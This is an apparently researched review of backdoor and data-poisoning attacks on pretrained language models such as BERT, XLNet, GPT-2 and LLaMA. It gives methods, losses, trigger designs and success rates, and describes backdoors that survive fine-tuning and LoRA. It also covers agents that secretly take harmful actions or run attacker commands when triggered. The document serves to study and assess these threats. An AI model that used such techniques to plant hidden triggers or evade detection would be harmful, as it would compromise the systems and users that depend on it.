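Spam was the hardest target. The best attack that left the filter usable got just under 60% of triggered spam through, and the attacker needed the user's own dataset. Substituting Lingspam gave a slightly higher success rate, but the model's clean score was 68.8, low enough that most users would discard it. Kurita and colleagues suspect that the obvious signs of spam, like repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes, outweigh the trigger. Diluted attention is a less likely explanation, because they inserted about one trigger for every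 11 words in all three tasks.

In the spam attack, the model did not learn the backdoor at all with the penalty strength that had worked elsewhere, so the researchers used held-out Enron e-mails to choose a much weaker penalty. An attacker who had only Lingspam could not have tuned the penalty this way.

The position of the trigger hardly mattered. In five runs on SST-2 with triggers at different random positions, the success rate was 100% every time.

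### How much the embedding contributes

To separate the effects of the two parts of their attack, Kurita and colleagues compared several variants on SST-2. They used a higher learning rate and smaller batches than before, which weakens all the attacks and makes the differences between them easier to see. The columns show the attacker's dataset, and the entries are attack success rates.

| Variant | SST-2 | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
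|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIPPLe alone | 50.5 | 29.6 | 14.3 | 10.3 |
| Surgery alone | 38.6 | 30.1 | 32.0 | 32.7 |
| Surgery, then plain poisoning | 50.7 | 29.0 | 37.6 | 57.2 |
| RIPPLe, then surgery | 34.9 | 25.7 | 38.0 | 35.3 |
| Surgery, then RIPPLe | 63.1 | 52.8 | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Surgery followed by RIPPLe gave the best results on three of the four datasets and came close to the best on Amazon. Kurita and colleagues think that surgery gives RIPPLe a good starting point for finding effective weights. Surgery after RIPPLe probably does worse because RIPPLe has already adapted the rest of the network to a different embedding for the trigger.

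Yang and colleagues went further and changed only the trigger's embedding, which is 768 of BERT-base's 110 million weights. They trained this vector directly instead of averaging the embeddings of existing words. After clean fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 98.3% to 100% of the time in all four combinations of SST-2 and IMDb, and clean accuracy was at most 0.3 points below that of an untampered model. So at the standard settings, an attacker may need neither the gradient penalty nor any change to the attention layers.

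This attack also does little damage to the model before fine-tuning, because a text without the trigger never uses the changed vector. For a finished classifier that the user won't train again, Yang and colleagues needed no data from the task or a similar one. Using ordinary Wikipedia text, they reached a 100% attack success rate on SST-2, and clean accuracy stayed at 92.55%. Plain poisoning with the same text cut clean accuracy to 62.39%. They did not test the version without task data on models that the user later fine-tunes.

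### Planting the backdoor in the lower layers

Li and colleagues looked for a backdoor that would survive more aggressive fine-tuning. They noted that earlier attacks compute the trigger loss only from the top layer's output, so these attacks mainly change the upper layers. The user's fine-tuning also changes the outputs of those layers most.

To find which layers a backdoor affects, researchers measured how far apart a model's vectors were for a text containing a trigger and the same text containing a harmless rare token instead. In a model poisoned with RIPPLe, the classification token's vectors were nearly the same in the lower layers and separated only in the higher ones.

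An alternative, layerwise weight poisoning, applies the trigger loss to the classification token's vector at every layer. The lower layers then learn to respond to the trigger too, so the vector has already moved towards the attacker's class when it reaches the upper layers. Fine-tuning changes the lower layers less than the upper ones.

A backdoor in the lower layers still depends on the upper ones, because the user's task layer takes the top layer's output vector as its input. Fine-tuning weakened the response to the trigger in the last few layers. This probably explains why layerwise poisoning worked better than earlier attacks at high learning rates but was still far from perfect.

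### Several tokens as one trigger

Li and colleagues also wanted to defeat a simple check in which the user inserts each token in the vocabulary into some test sentences and looks for one that always produces the same label. This is feasible for BERT, whose vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. They made the backdoor respond only when two tokens appear together, and trained the model to ignore either one alone. In their example, the model still rated a positive review 98% positive with "cf" added, but rated it 99% negative with both "cf" and "bb". To check every combination, a user would have to try about 450 million pairs, or about 4.5 trillion sets of three.

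The table shows their attack success rates. They used a learning rate of 0.0001 for sentiment, five times the rate in Kurita and colleagues' main experiments, and 0.00005 for spam. Each text contained one trigger, regardless of the text's length.

| User's data | Attacker's data | Plain poisoning | RIPPLe | Layerwise, one token | Layerwise, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 56.5 | 54.5 |
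| SST-2 | IMDb | 14.4 | 16.0 | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 17.7 | 24.5 | 44.0 | 39.0 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 13.8 |
| Enron | Enron | 33.6 | 20.4 | 48.4 | 72.4 |
| Enron | Lingspam | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 32.2 |
| Lingspam | Lingspam | 82.1 | 85.2 | 81.2 | 91.2 |
| Lingspam | Enron | 44.2 | 36.2 | 79.2 | 92.0 |

Li and colleagues left embedding surgery out of their comparison with RIPPLe because they considered it unfair to include, so the comparison is less favourable to layerwise poisoning than it looks. At a learning rate of 0.00002, all the methods worked. Layerwise poisoning also reduced accuracy somewhat. When the attacker had SST-2, the user's clean accuracy on it was 92.5% with an untampered model and 91.0% with RIPPLe. With layerwise poisoning, it was 89.5% for a one-token trigger and 87.5% for a two-token trigger. The latter is 5 points below the untampered model,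 a drop that a careful user might notice.

Long reviews were still hard to attack with layerwise poisoning. When the attacker used SST-2 and the user fine-tuned on IMDb, the attack succeeded only 15% of the time with one trigger, but 55.7% with ten.

Two-token triggers did surprisingly well on spam, reaching 72.4% on Enron with a clean score of 98.6. Li and colleagues assume that the model had to learn a connection between the two tokens and that fine-tuning does not easily erase it. Even plain poisoning reached 82.1% on Lingspam, which suggests that spam filters aren't always hard to attack.

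In their survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured both attacks on SST-2 with BERT. Kurita and colleagues' attack had a success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 91.1%, while Li and colleagues' had a success rate of 90.1% and a clean accuracy of 91.9%. Kurita and colleagues' triggers raised a text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model, by 351, and the combined triggers raised it by 703. A two-token trigger is harder to find by searching the vocabulary, but the larger rise in perplexity makes it easier to notice in the text.

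### What later work changed

These attacks assumed a rare trigger, a guessable task and ordinary fine-tuning. None of the three assumptions looks quite the same today.

The trigger can also be an ordinary name. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and the attack succeeded 100% of the time on SST-2 with 92% clean accuracy. Such names are common in the news but presumably rare in film reviews. A company could in principle use such a backdoor to make sentiment classifiers favour it. Shen and colleagues found that, for their task-agnostic backdoors, fine-tuning does not erase common trigger words more easily than rare ones, contrary to what Kurita and colleagues had expected.

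A newer attack, described in *MetaBackdoor* (2026), uses no trigger word. It makes a large language model output its confidential instructions when the input reaches a certain length. The attack still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, practically the same as an untampered model's, so an accuracy check would not have exposed the backdoor.

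A rough guess at the task is not always enough for a backdoor to work well. Shen and colleagues built backdoors with RIPPLe and embedding surgery on SST-2 and tried them on other datasets. One trigger was enough to change the label on SST-2, but the longest reviews needed 4.03 on average. Attacks on abuse detection for Twitter posts needed many more insertions than attacks on SST-2, although the texts are about equally short. An attacker who prepares for film reviews can probably attack other reviews by adding more triggers, but the attack is much less likely to work on a different kind of task.

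The biggest change is in how users usually fine-tune. Kurita and colleagues assumed that the user would update every weight, but many users now train only a LoRA adapter. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) compared the two methods on models with plain rare-word backdoors, using IMDb as the attacker's substitute for SST-2. After full fine-tuning, the attack's success rate was 77.6% in BERT-large, 13.8% in RoBERTa-large and 33.7% in a LLaMA model. After LoRA, it was at least 99.7% in all three. Luong and Chen attribute the difference mainly to LoRA's changes being small relative to the original weights, and less to their simple structure.

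Full fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor either. When Luong and Chen used film reviews to attack a classifier of product reviews, the backdoor in the LLaMA model still worked 99.6% of the time after full fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues similarly report that plain poisoning kept a success rate of 99.6% after full fine-tuning and between 97.9% and 100% after four methods that train fewer weights. A user with a LoRA adapter is thus an easier target than the user Kurita and colleagues had in mind, and the attacker may not need RIPPLe.

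*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that, like RIPPLe, relies on agreement between gradients. It used three newer text generators with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. After further training on clean SST-2 data, the success rate of plain backdoors fell to 70% in the smallest model and to 0% and 4% in the other two, while backdoors with aligned gradients stayed at 100% in all three. When the researchers went on to train the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on mathematics and programming, without any film reviews, the aligned backdoor's success rate fell to 67%.

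## TrojanLM, an attack tested on BERT, XLNet and GPT-2

The attacks on sentiment and spam classifiers mostly used rare strings such as "cf" as triggers. TrojanLM, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the IEEE's European security symposium in 2021, uses ordinary words and hides them in complete sentences. It also targets question answering and text generation, where an attack has to do more than produce a wrong label.

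### Ordinary words in fluent sentences

Ordinary words appear in normal text, so Zhang and colleagues combined them to avoid setting off the backdoor by accident. With an "and" trigger such as "turn" and "window", the backdoor should respond only when both words are present. With an "xor" (short for "exclusive or") trigger, it should respond when exactly one is. They tested four single nouns, including "Alice" and "noodles", four noun-verb pairs, and four noun-adjective pairs, such as "forest" and "frozen".

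Trigger words inserted into a text at random are easy to spot, so TrojanLM puts them in a sentence that fits the surrounding text. An ordinary language model can't easily write such a sentence, because it generates text from left to right and can't take into account a word that must appear later. The researchers therefore fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 to write a sentence that includes a few required words and fits a neighbouring sentence. Given "The new TV series is so popular on Netflix" and the names Alice and Bob, it wrote "Alice's boyfriend Bob is a great fit for this series."

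### A stand-in task layer

To train a backdoor for a particular task, the attacker needs a task layer on top of the pre-trained model, but the user will later replace this layer with a new one. If the attacker's layer also learned from triggered texts, it could learn part of the backdoor, for example by learning to recognise an odd vector that the pre-trained model produces for these texts. Replacing the layer would then remove that part of the backdoor.

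Zhang and colleagues avoid this by letting the stand-in layer learn only from clean texts. If $L_c$ is the loss on clean texts and $L_t$ the loss on triggered ones, training adjusts the stand-in layer to lower $L_c$ alone, and the pre-trained model to lower

$$L_c + \alpha L_t$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the backdoor counts. The pre-trained model then has to give triggered texts an output representation that a layer trained on clean data already assigns to the attacker's class. The user's own layer, which also learns from clean data, should then do the same. Unlike RIPPLe, this method has no term for conflicts between the two gradients.

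### Counterexamples with one trigger word

An "and" trigger doesn't work properly if the attacker trains only on sentences that contain both words. In such data, either word alone predicts the attacker's label perfectly, so training doesn't teach the model to require both.

Suppose a simple classifier adds up points for the label "harmless". The words of a toxic comment contribute −4, and each trigger word adds 6. With both trigger words the total is 8, which gives "harmless" a probability of almost 100%, so the training loss is low. But one trigger word alone gives a total of 2, or 88%, and the backdoor activates by mistake. Adding counterexamples, which contain only one of the two words and keep their correct label, makes training favour a smaller contribution per word. At 3 points each, one word gives a total of −1, or 27%, and both give 2, or 88%.

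Zhang and colleagues measured how often toxicity classifiers correctly labeled comments containing only one of the two words. Each cell shows two accuracies, the first with the pre-trained model frozen and the second after full fine-tuning.

| Model | Trigger | Without counterexamples | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Noun and verb | 57% / 64% | 94% / 95% |
| BERT | Noun and adjective | 56% / 67% | 94% / 96% |
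| XLNet | Noun and verb | 20% / 27% | 98% / 98% |
| XLNet | Noun and adjective | 23% / 36% | 99% / 99% |

Without counterexamples, a single trigger word activated the backdoor in XLNet most of the time. In GPT-2, with the model frozen, prompts containing one trigger word also produced toxic replies 55% to 66% of the time. Counterexamples cut this to between 4% and 9%.

Other groups also used counterexamples. Li and colleagues needed them for their pairs of rare tokens. *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring* (2022) uses them with unlikely combinations of common words, such as "green idea nose", to mark a model so that its owner can later recognise it. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) uses them too, but reports that simple counterexamples don't prevent every false activation when the trigger words can appear in any part of a prompt.

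An "xor" trigger is harder, and the points system shows why. Let $b$ be the score of a text without trigger words, which is negative, and let the two words add $w_1$ and $w_2$. Each word alone has to flip the label, so $b + w_1 > 0$ and $b + w_2 > 0$. Adding these gives $w_1 + w_2 > -2b$, and therefore

$$b + w_1 + w_2 > -b > 0$$

An "xor" trigger flips the label when either word appears alone, but not when both appear. A classifier that only adds up a score for each word can't implement this, because if each word alone flips the label, both together flip it too. The network therefore has to compute how the two words interact.

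The "xor" attack on BERT worked only some of the time. When the goal was to make harmless comments look toxic, it succeeded 86% to 87% of the time after full fine-tuning, and at least 98% of comments with both trigger words kept their correct label. When the goal was to make toxic comments look harmless, it succeeded 94% of the time, but only 44% to 46% of comments with both words got the correct label. On question answering, the success rate was 41% to 49%.

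### Results on three tasks

The table gives the attack success rates for single-noun triggers and for "and" triggers. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a frozen pre-trained model and the second for full fine-tuning. The question-answering tests used only full fine-tuning.

| Task | Model | One noun | Noun and verb | Noun and adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless comment classed as toxic | BERT | 99.3 / 95.5 | 94.8 / 91.8 | 94.5 / 91.8 |
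| Harmless comment classed as toxic | XLNet | 90.8 / 88.5 | 90.7 / 86.3 | 90.5 / 86.5 |
| Toxic comment classed as harmless | BERT | 98.5 / 96.3 | 96.8 / 96.5 | 97.3 / 97.0 |
| Toxic comment classed as harmless | XLNet | 96.8 / 96.3 | 96.3 / 96.3 | 95.8 / 95.8 |
| Question answering | BERT | 83.0 | 92.5 | 87.9 |
| Question answering | XLNet | 78.8 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Toxic text completion | GPT-2 | 97.0 / 73.7 | 94.9 / 78.8 | 94.0 / 79.8 |

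The toxicity classifiers learned from about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. Only about one test comment in ten is toxic, so a classifier that labeled every comment harmless would be right about 90% of the time. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure, and Zhang and colleagues report AUC (area under the curve) instead. AUC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment as more toxic than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Untampered models scored 0.984 and tampered ones between 0.979 and 0.983, a difference few users would notice. Full fine-tuning lowered the attack's success rate by at most 4.4 points.

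The researchers tested question answering on SQuAD. The attacker adds a trigger sentence to the passage and succeeds if the model takes its answer from that sentence. In a passage about the Super Bowl, the added sentence was "We're not going to get clear until we see the potato in the uniform", and the model took its answer for the name of the home team from it. On clean passages, BERT still found the exact answer at least 79.3% of the time, compared with 80.1% for the untampered model. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often an untampered model would take its answer from an added sentence, so some of the successes may not be due to the backdoor.

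They also write that the type of trigger made little difference on this task, but the attack on XLNet succeeded 79% of the time with single nouns and 97% with pairs. One possible reason for the gap is that only the pairs came with counterexamples, which may have taught the model more precisely what to respond to.

For text completion, GPT-2 continued passages from web pages, and a reply counted as toxic if a separate classifier flagged at least one sentence in it. After full fine-tuning on 100,000 clean passages, GPT-2 gave toxic replies to 74% to 80% of triggered prompts and about 0.5% of clean ones. Perplexity on clean text barely changed, from 9.75 in the untampered model to at most 9.84.

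GPT-2 lost 14 to 23 points to full fine-tuning, far more than the classifiers did. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a classifier is fine-tuned on one label per text, while GPT-2 is trained to produce a clean continuation at every token, which directly counteracts toxic writing. Toxic replies to clean prompts also fell, from 2.5% or more with the frozen model to about 0.5%. GPT-2 would also learn harmless continuations for trigger words that occur in the clean passages. This would weaken single nouns more than pairs, whose two words rarely occur together, and single nouns did lose the most. But the tasks also define success differently, and nobody fine-tuned a GPT-2 classifier for comparison, so the effect of the model can't be separated from that of the task.

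To test whether the sentences help, the researchers also built a version that inserts the bare trigger words at random positions. They conclude that sentences make the attack much stronger. This holds for question answering, where bare words succeeded 69% to 72% of the time with BERT, and for text completion, where they reached 47% to 70% after full fine-tuning. The toxicity results are less clear. Bare single nouns did badly in frozen BERT, at 49% and 71%, but when the attack aimed to pass toxic comments off as harmless, bare pairs worked as well as sentences (97% to 98%). In most tests, sentences also made the triggers harder for two existing detectors to find.

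### Substitute data and two tasks at once

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with substitute data by using abusive tweets to plant the backdoor in BERT, then attacking the classifier of Wikipedia comments with the pre-trained model frozen. The success rate was 90% to 97%, and clean accuracy was about 91%. If they tested on the full set of comments, that accuracy is hardly better than a classifier would get by labelling every comment harmless. They give no AUC for this experiment.

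In the question-answering experiment, a model backdoored using questions about CNN news articles and then tested on SQuAD took its answer from the trigger sentence 96% to 98% of the time. However, it found the exact answer in only 58% to 59% of clean passages, more than 20 points below an untampered BERT. The researchers present both experiments as evidence that the attack transfers well. The backdoor did transfer, but a user who compared the question-answering model with published scores would probably reject it.

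Zhang and colleagues also tried to prepare one BERT for two possible tasks, toxicity classification and question answering, by adding their losses together. The compute needed for training grows in proportion to the number of tasks. With the model frozen, attacks on question answering worked as well as before, succeeding 93% to 97% of the time. In toxicity classification, making harmless comments look toxic worked only 44% to 50% of the time. Making toxic comments look harmless worked 97% of the time with single nouns and with noun–adjective pairs, but 53% with noun–verb pairs. They suspect a trade-off between the tasks. They call this version task-agnostic, but the attacker still has to list the tasks in advance and have data for each.

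### How the sentences look to people

Zhang and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for short online jobs, to rate sentences from 1 to 5 without knowing their source. The columns give the ratings for the real next sentence from a web page, the same sentence with a few words randomly changed, a sentence written by ordinary GPT-2, and one written by the generator that produces TrojanLM's trigger sentences.

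| Rating | Real sentence | Randomly changed | GPT-2 | TrojanLM's generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.77 | 2.81 | 3.67 | 3.84 |
| Fit with context | 2.98 | Not tested | 3.29 | 3.54 |

The generator scored slightly better than real text, which suggests that the raters weren't very discerning. More importantly, the required words in this test came from the real next sentence, so they already suited the context. An attacker has to fit the same words into every text, even where they rarely belong, such as "potato" in a passage about football. One trigger sentence in the GPT-2 experiments, for example, describes a solar eclipse as "frozen light" falling over a forest. The ratings show that the generator writes well when it has suitable words, but they are weaker evidence that readers would overlook real triggers.

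In a second study, workers judged whether adding the trigger sentence would change the correct answer. They thought it would for 16% of the toxicity examples and 21% of the question-answering examples. Some of the attack's successes may therefore be reasonable responses to a change in the text's meaning.

A third study checked the automatic toxicity scores for GPT-2's replies. Workers agreed with the classifier on 93% of the replies it had labeled toxic, and found only 2% of the others toxic. The success rates for text completion therefore seem to reflect toxicity that people also recognize.

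### Poisoned fine-tuning data

The same triggers can also enter through the user's own training data. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, class TrojanLM as an attack on the pre-training phase, but Zhang and colleagues also tested this route by fine-tuning a clean GPT-2 on data containing 2.5% poisoned examples.

After full fine-tuning on poisoned data, GPT-2 gave toxic replies to 60% of prompts with single-noun triggers, 66% with noun–verb pairs and 73% with noun–adjective pairs. These rates are 7 to 14 points lower than with tampered weights. About 5% of replies to clean prompts were also toxic, roughly ten times the rate for fully fine-tuned models that began with tampered weights. One likely reason is that those models had a round of training on clean data only, while this one was trained on poisoned data until the end.

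### How many poisoned examples are enough

Percentages such as 2.5% are a poor guide to what an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German when a trigger appeared. The success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. According to a formula they fitted to the results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more poisoned examples. The learning rate mattered much more, and cutting it to a sixteenth raised the number needed from 20 to 90.

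They found the same pattern in pre-training. With 250 poisoned documents, models of 600 million to 13 billion weights learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough for any of them. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens in the largest model's training data.

If Zhang and colleagues used the same 100,000 passages as in their main experiment, their 2.5% was about 2,500 examples. That is far more than it took to backdoor GPT-3.5-turbo, but they tested only that percentage, so GPT-2 might have learned the backdoor from fewer.

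More complicated behaviour seems to need more examples. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, studied a backdoor that makes an agent carry out an extra, harmful action without mentioning it to the user. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model 161 times, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this criterion, even when these made up nearly half of the data. Successful installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

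The number of poisoned documents needed also rises if the backdoor has to survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pre-training text of a model with 4 billion weights, then used clean data to turn the model into an agent. When poison made up 0.1% of the text, 20% of the triggered prompts led the agent to run the attacker's command in at least one of 32 attempts. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that sufficed for gibberish, the figure was 1.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

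That experiment used a rare string as its trigger. An ordinary-looking file path worked much better, reaching 93% at the 0.1% level, compared with the rare string's average of 11% over three runs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in material added to an unrelated task.

Clean data also matters, much as counterexamples did for TrojanLM. In experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues, the backdoor was almost inactive without the trigger in 31 of 36 successfully backdoored models when clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, but in only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were in the majority.

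Adding clean examples can even create a backdoor that the poisoned ones alone fail to create. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers mixed in 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the copy answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. About 500 poisoned lists were still necessary, however much clean data they added.

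Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name and the number task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so a model trained only on those lists can link the German influence to either. The clean lists contain the task without the influence, so adding them leaves only the name to link it to. Someone who checks a suspicious batch of training data by fine-tuning a model on that batch alone could therefore find nothing wrong with it.

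## Backdoors built without knowing the downstream task

RIPPLe, layerwise poisoning and TrojanLM all train a model towards a label such as "positive" or "harmless", so the attacker has to guess the downstream task. Three attacks from 2021 avoid this guess by corrupting the model's output representation, which the classifier takes as its input whatever the task.

### A fixed vector instead of a label

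Shen and colleagues trained BERT to give the classification token one fixed vector, which they call a predefined output representation, whenever the text contains the trigger. In their illustration, the model turns "I love the book Don Quixote!" into a vector of 768 ones, and a classifier of Amazon reviews labels the sentence negative.

A task layer always gives the same vector the same label, so every triggered text should get the same label once the user has finished training. The attacker needs no examples from the task to achieve this. The user's clean texts don't produce the vector, so the training data doesn't directly determine its label. The label depends on which side of the boundary between the classes the vector happens to fall on. Task-specific attacks avoid this chance by making triggered texts resemble clean texts of the class the attacker wants.

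A model that learned only to output the fixed vector $V$ would soon output it for clean text too. To prevent this, Shen and colleagues use a second copy of BERT whose weights stay frozen. On clean text, the loss penalises any difference between the two models' vectors, token by token. On triggered text, the same penalty applies to every token except the classification token, whose vector has to approach $V$. Leaving out constant factors, the loss for a triggered text is

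$$L = \lVert T_0 - V \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \geq 1} \lVert T_i - T_i' \rVert^2$$

Here $T_i$ is the tampered model's vector for token $i$, $T_i'$ is the frozen copy's, and position 0 is the classification token. The training needs only unlabelled text, and the attacker discards the frozen copy afterwards. After fine-tuning on Amazon reviews and Twitter posts, the tampered models had about the same clean accuracy as an untampered BERT.

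### Counting insertions

Shen and colleagues measure an attack by the smallest number of triggers, inserted at random positions, that changes the classifier's label to the trigger's label. They use this count instead of attack success rate because the success rate depends heavily on the length of the text. If a review is still classified as positive with one "cf" but as negative with two, the count is 2. They average the count over texts that don't already have the trigger's label.

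On Amazon reviews, the trigger "uw" had to be inserted 1.07 times on average, making up about 1% of the text's characters.

The table compares their attack with RIPPLe plus embedding surgery. The attacker prepared the RIPPLe models with SST-2, and each figure is the average number of insertions over five short triggers.

| Task | User's data | Fixed vector | RIPPLe with surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
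| Sentiment | SST-2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | Amazon | 1.30 | 2.35 |
| Sentiment | Yelp | 1.29 | 3.27 |
| Sentiment | IMDb | 1.53 | 4.03 |
| Toxicity | OffensEval | 1.00 | 1.95 |
| Toxicity | Twitter | 1.14 | 6.27 |
| Toxicity | Jigsaw | 1.54 | 2.33 |
| Spam | Enron | 5.02 | 9.30 |
| Spam | Lingspam | 6.17 | 8.85 |

The two attacks work equally well on SST-2, the only dataset RIPPLe was prepared for. The fixed vector does better on the other datasets, and the gap is widest on Twitter posts. An attacker who has guessed the task correctly therefore gains little from a fixed vector on short texts.

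The spam results show that the fixed vector is only an approximation. If a single trigger produced exactly $V$, the rest of the text would make no difference and every count would be 1. Enron e-mails are about as long as IMDb reviews, yet they needed more than three times as many triggers, so length can't fully explain the counts. Individual triggers also differ widely from the averages. On Lingspam, "mb" needed 2.85 insertions and "bb" needed 9.73.

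These users trained on only 8,000 examples each, which favours the attacker, because a backdoor weakens when the user has much more data.

### XLNet, averaged vectors and named entities

The method also worked on other pre-trained models. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a backdoored XLNet on Amazon reviews, inserting "cf" once was always enough, while "uw" had to be inserted 1.17 times on average. For BART, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and ALBERT, the averages ranged from 1.03 to 3.13. Clean accuracy was between 93.5% and 95.9% for all five models. Shen and colleagues did not test GPT-2.

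Some classifiers average the vectors of all tokens instead of using the classification token. An attacker can target this average, and when Shen and colleagues did so, the two triggers they tried needed 1.29 and 1.00 insertions. They also built one model with a trigger for each design, since an attacker can't know which design the user will choose. These triggers needed 1.41 and 1.68 insertions.

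For named entity recognition, the attack has to change the vectors of all the tokens in a triggered text. With the trigger "cf", accuracy on names of people, places and organisations fell from 98.47% to 0%, and with "tq" it fell to 0.05%. The model labelled most of the names as ordinary words. That label is correct for ordinary words, so accuracy over all words fell much less, from 99.71% to 73.13%.

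### Opposite vectors for opposite labels

A single trigger may be useless. For example, a spammer gains nothing if the trigger's vector lands in the "spam" class. Shen and colleagues therefore put several triggers into one model, each with its own vector, and looked for vectors that would land in different classes.

Suppose that the task layer is linear and computes the scores $WV + B$, where $W$ has one row of weights per class and $B$ has one number per class, the bias. With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. Let $w$ be the first row of $W$ minus the second, and $b$ the first bias minus the second. The vector $V$ gets the first label if

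$$w \cdot V + b > 0$$

For the opposite vector, $-V$, the left side becomes $-w \cdot V + b$. The two expressions have opposite signs exactly when $|w \cdot V| > |b|$, and the two vectors then get different labels.

For example, let $V = (1, 1)$ and let the rows of $W$ be $(0.6, -0.1)$ for positive and $(-0.2, 0.3)$ for negative. Then $w \cdot V$ is 0.4.

| Bias B | Scores for V | Label | Scores for −V | Label |
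|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, −0.1) | (0.6, 0.0) | Positive | (−0.4, −0.2) | Negative |
| (0.3, −0.3) | (0.8, −0.2) | Positive | (−0.2, −0.4) | Positive |

In the first row $b$ is 0.2 and the labels differ. In the second it is 0.6, and both triggers produce "positive".

The bias should rarely be this large in BERT. A new task layer usually starts with biases of zero and random weights of about 0.02, so for a vector of 768 ones, $w \cdot V$ typically has a magnitude of about 0.8 before training. Fine-tuning like that of Kurita and colleagues moves each bias by at most about 0.06.

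In practice, though, the triggers often end up with the same label. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2024) retested the attack in *SynGhost* and measured how evenly the working triggers were spread over the labels. The score was 50% on most two-class tasks, which they take to mean that all the triggers produced one label. The score could also be 50% if half the triggers failed, but the average success rate on IMDb was 96%, so their interpretation is probably right for that task. On RTE the score was 83%, which requires triggers for both labels.

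The linear calculation leaves out at least two things that could explain this. Many users add a task layer that contains a hidden layer, so it need not treat $V$ and $-V$ symmetrically. Fine-tuning also changes the pre-trained model, so the vectors that reach the task layer may no longer be opposite.

### More than two classes

For tasks with more classes, Shen and colleagues compared two sets of vectors. The gradual set has nine vectors that change step by step from all −1 to all 1. For the symmetric set, they divided each vector into three equal blocks and filled each block with either 1 or −1, which gives $2^3 = 8$ vectors in four opposite pairs. They repeated the experiment ten times and measured the share of classes that at least one trigger could produce.

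For comparison, the last column gives the expected coverage if each trigger landed in one of $c$ classes at random. This is $1 - (1 - 1/c)^n$, where $n$ is the number of triggers in the symmetric set.

| Data | Classes | Gradual set | Symmetric set | Random landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 75% | 95% | 90% |
| Subjects | 4 | 77.5% | 90% | 90% |
| YouTube | 9 | 45.6% | 67.8% | 61% |
| YouTube, about twice as many triggers | 9 | 58% | 82% | 85% |

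The symmetric set is clearly the better choice, as Shen and colleagues conclude, but it does only about as well as chance, so there is little sign that the symmetry itself steers triggers into different classes. The gradual set does worse than chance, probably because neighbouring vectors are so similar that they tend to land in the same class. An attacker can reach more classes by using more triggers. Eight triggers can reach at most eight of the nine YouTube classes.

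### NeuBA, BadPre and SynGhost

NeuBA also assigns a preset vector to texts that contain a trigger. In *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* (first posted in 2021, published in 2023), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues added this as a task during ordinary pre-training, instead of training the model to match a frozen copy. They attacked both language and image models.

Shen and colleagues compared their attack with NeuBA, using six mathematical symbols as triggers. With one symbol at the start of the text, their model had an average success rate of 78.3%, compared with 31.0% for the model published by NeuBA's developers. Two versions of NeuBA that Shen and colleagues trained themselves reached 30.6% and 36.1%. The average number of insertions was 2.12 for Shen and colleagues' model and 5.81 for the published NeuBA model.

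*Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models* concludes that backdoor attacks can easily control fine-tuned models on any downstream task. The six trigger symbols in the published NeuBA model worked 31% of the time on average, which looks much weaker than that, but one symbol worked 98.7% of the time and the other five between 6.5% and 29.8%. An attacker who can test all six would use the best one. That symbol still needed 4.38 insertions on average at random positions, so it seems to work much better at the start of a text than elsewhere. The insertion count therefore understates how well NeuBA would work for an attacker who can choose where to put the symbol.

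*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) continued BERT's masked-word training with some texts that contained a trigger, and replaced the correct answers for those texts with random words. This taught the model, without a preset vector, to produce useless representations whenever a text contained a trigger. The attacker aims for wrong answers rather than any particular label.

The table shows scores on triggered inputs for five of the ten tasks. When an input has two parts, the trigger is in the first.

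| Task | Measure | Untampered BERT | BadPre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | Accuracy | 92.2 | 51.3 |
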